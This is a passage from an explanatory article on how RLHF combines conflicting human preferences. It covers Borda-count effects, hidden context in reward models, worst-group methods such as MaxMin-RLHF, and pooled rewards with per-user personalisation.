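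This can favour a compromise. Suppose the 60 like short answers best, then medium, then long, while the other 40 now like medium answers best, then long, then short.

| Length | Preferred to short | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Medium answers win, although 60% of people prefer short ones. That 60% could make short answers win by pretending to like medium answers least, which would lower the average for medium answers to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that trainers therefore have an incentive to misreport what they want.

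The Borda count also ignores how much each option matters to people. In the main example given by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If reading about the grant leaves 80% of students worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 10 units, mentioning it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of students still prefer the answer that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

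Their alternative is to predict a range of values for each response instead of a single score. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that people prefer response a to response b is

Φ[(μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. A large σ indicates that something the model can't see has a strong effect on people's judgements of that response.

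The researchers tested this on comparisons about helpfulness and comparisons about harmlessness. When they trained a model on only one kind, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in predicted value for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they combined the two kinds without labelling them, the figure dropped to 53%, which showed that the method had detected the mix of aims in the data.

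They then scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises responses that are good by one standard but terrible by the other. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best version using the low-end scores preferred it 13% of the time. That version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

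However, a wide range doesn't show why people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count careless answers as hidden context too, so the 60–40 split and a crowd that makes many mistakes could produce similar ranges. They recommend that designers read the responses with the widest ranges to find the cause.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Once the groups and their aims are known, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Chhan and colleagues cite two methods from 2024, *MaxMin-RLHF* and *Group Robust Preference Optimization*, for making the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. For example, the original 60 and 40 might value the three lengths as follows.

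| Length | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Long | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.2 |

Maximising the lowest value instead of the average changes the answers from short to medium length. This lowers the average by 0.08 but triples the value for the worst-off group.

This rule can also give one person far too much influence. Suppose a 101st trainer values short answers at 0, medium ones at 0.1 and long ones at 0.5. The lowest values are now 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the rule switches to long answers, which 60 people value at only 0.2. If the new trainer was careless or lying, everyone else bears the consequences. Applying the rule to groups of a minimum size would help, but someone must choose that size. The rule also needs values that are comparable between people, and "good"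 or "bad" feedback doesn't provide them.

### The case for one pooled reward

A single pooled reward works well when people's differences are unrelated to the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank options by their average value if individual deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on its shape. That might be roughly true if each person likes some answers a little more or less than average for unrelated reasons. It is false for the 60 and the 40, because anyone who likes short answers more than average likes long ones less than average.

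The same researchers also see an advantage in giving strong preferences less weight. Doing so hurts the low-income students in their example, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Pooling also makes better use of scarce feedback. If the 40 want the same thing as the 60 on most questions, a separate reward model for the 40 would have to learn those shared preferences from less than half the data.

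A chatbot can avoid favoring one group's preferred answer length by starting with a pooled default and letting each person change it. Cobot similarly kept separate values for each user. In its statement about GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default couldn't suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of personalities. Personal settings are less useful when one person's choice affects others, as with a robot in a shared kitchen or a chatbot's rules about dangerous requests. Designers then have to choose whether to prioritize the average or the worst-off group, even if they have better estimates of the trainers' accuracy.
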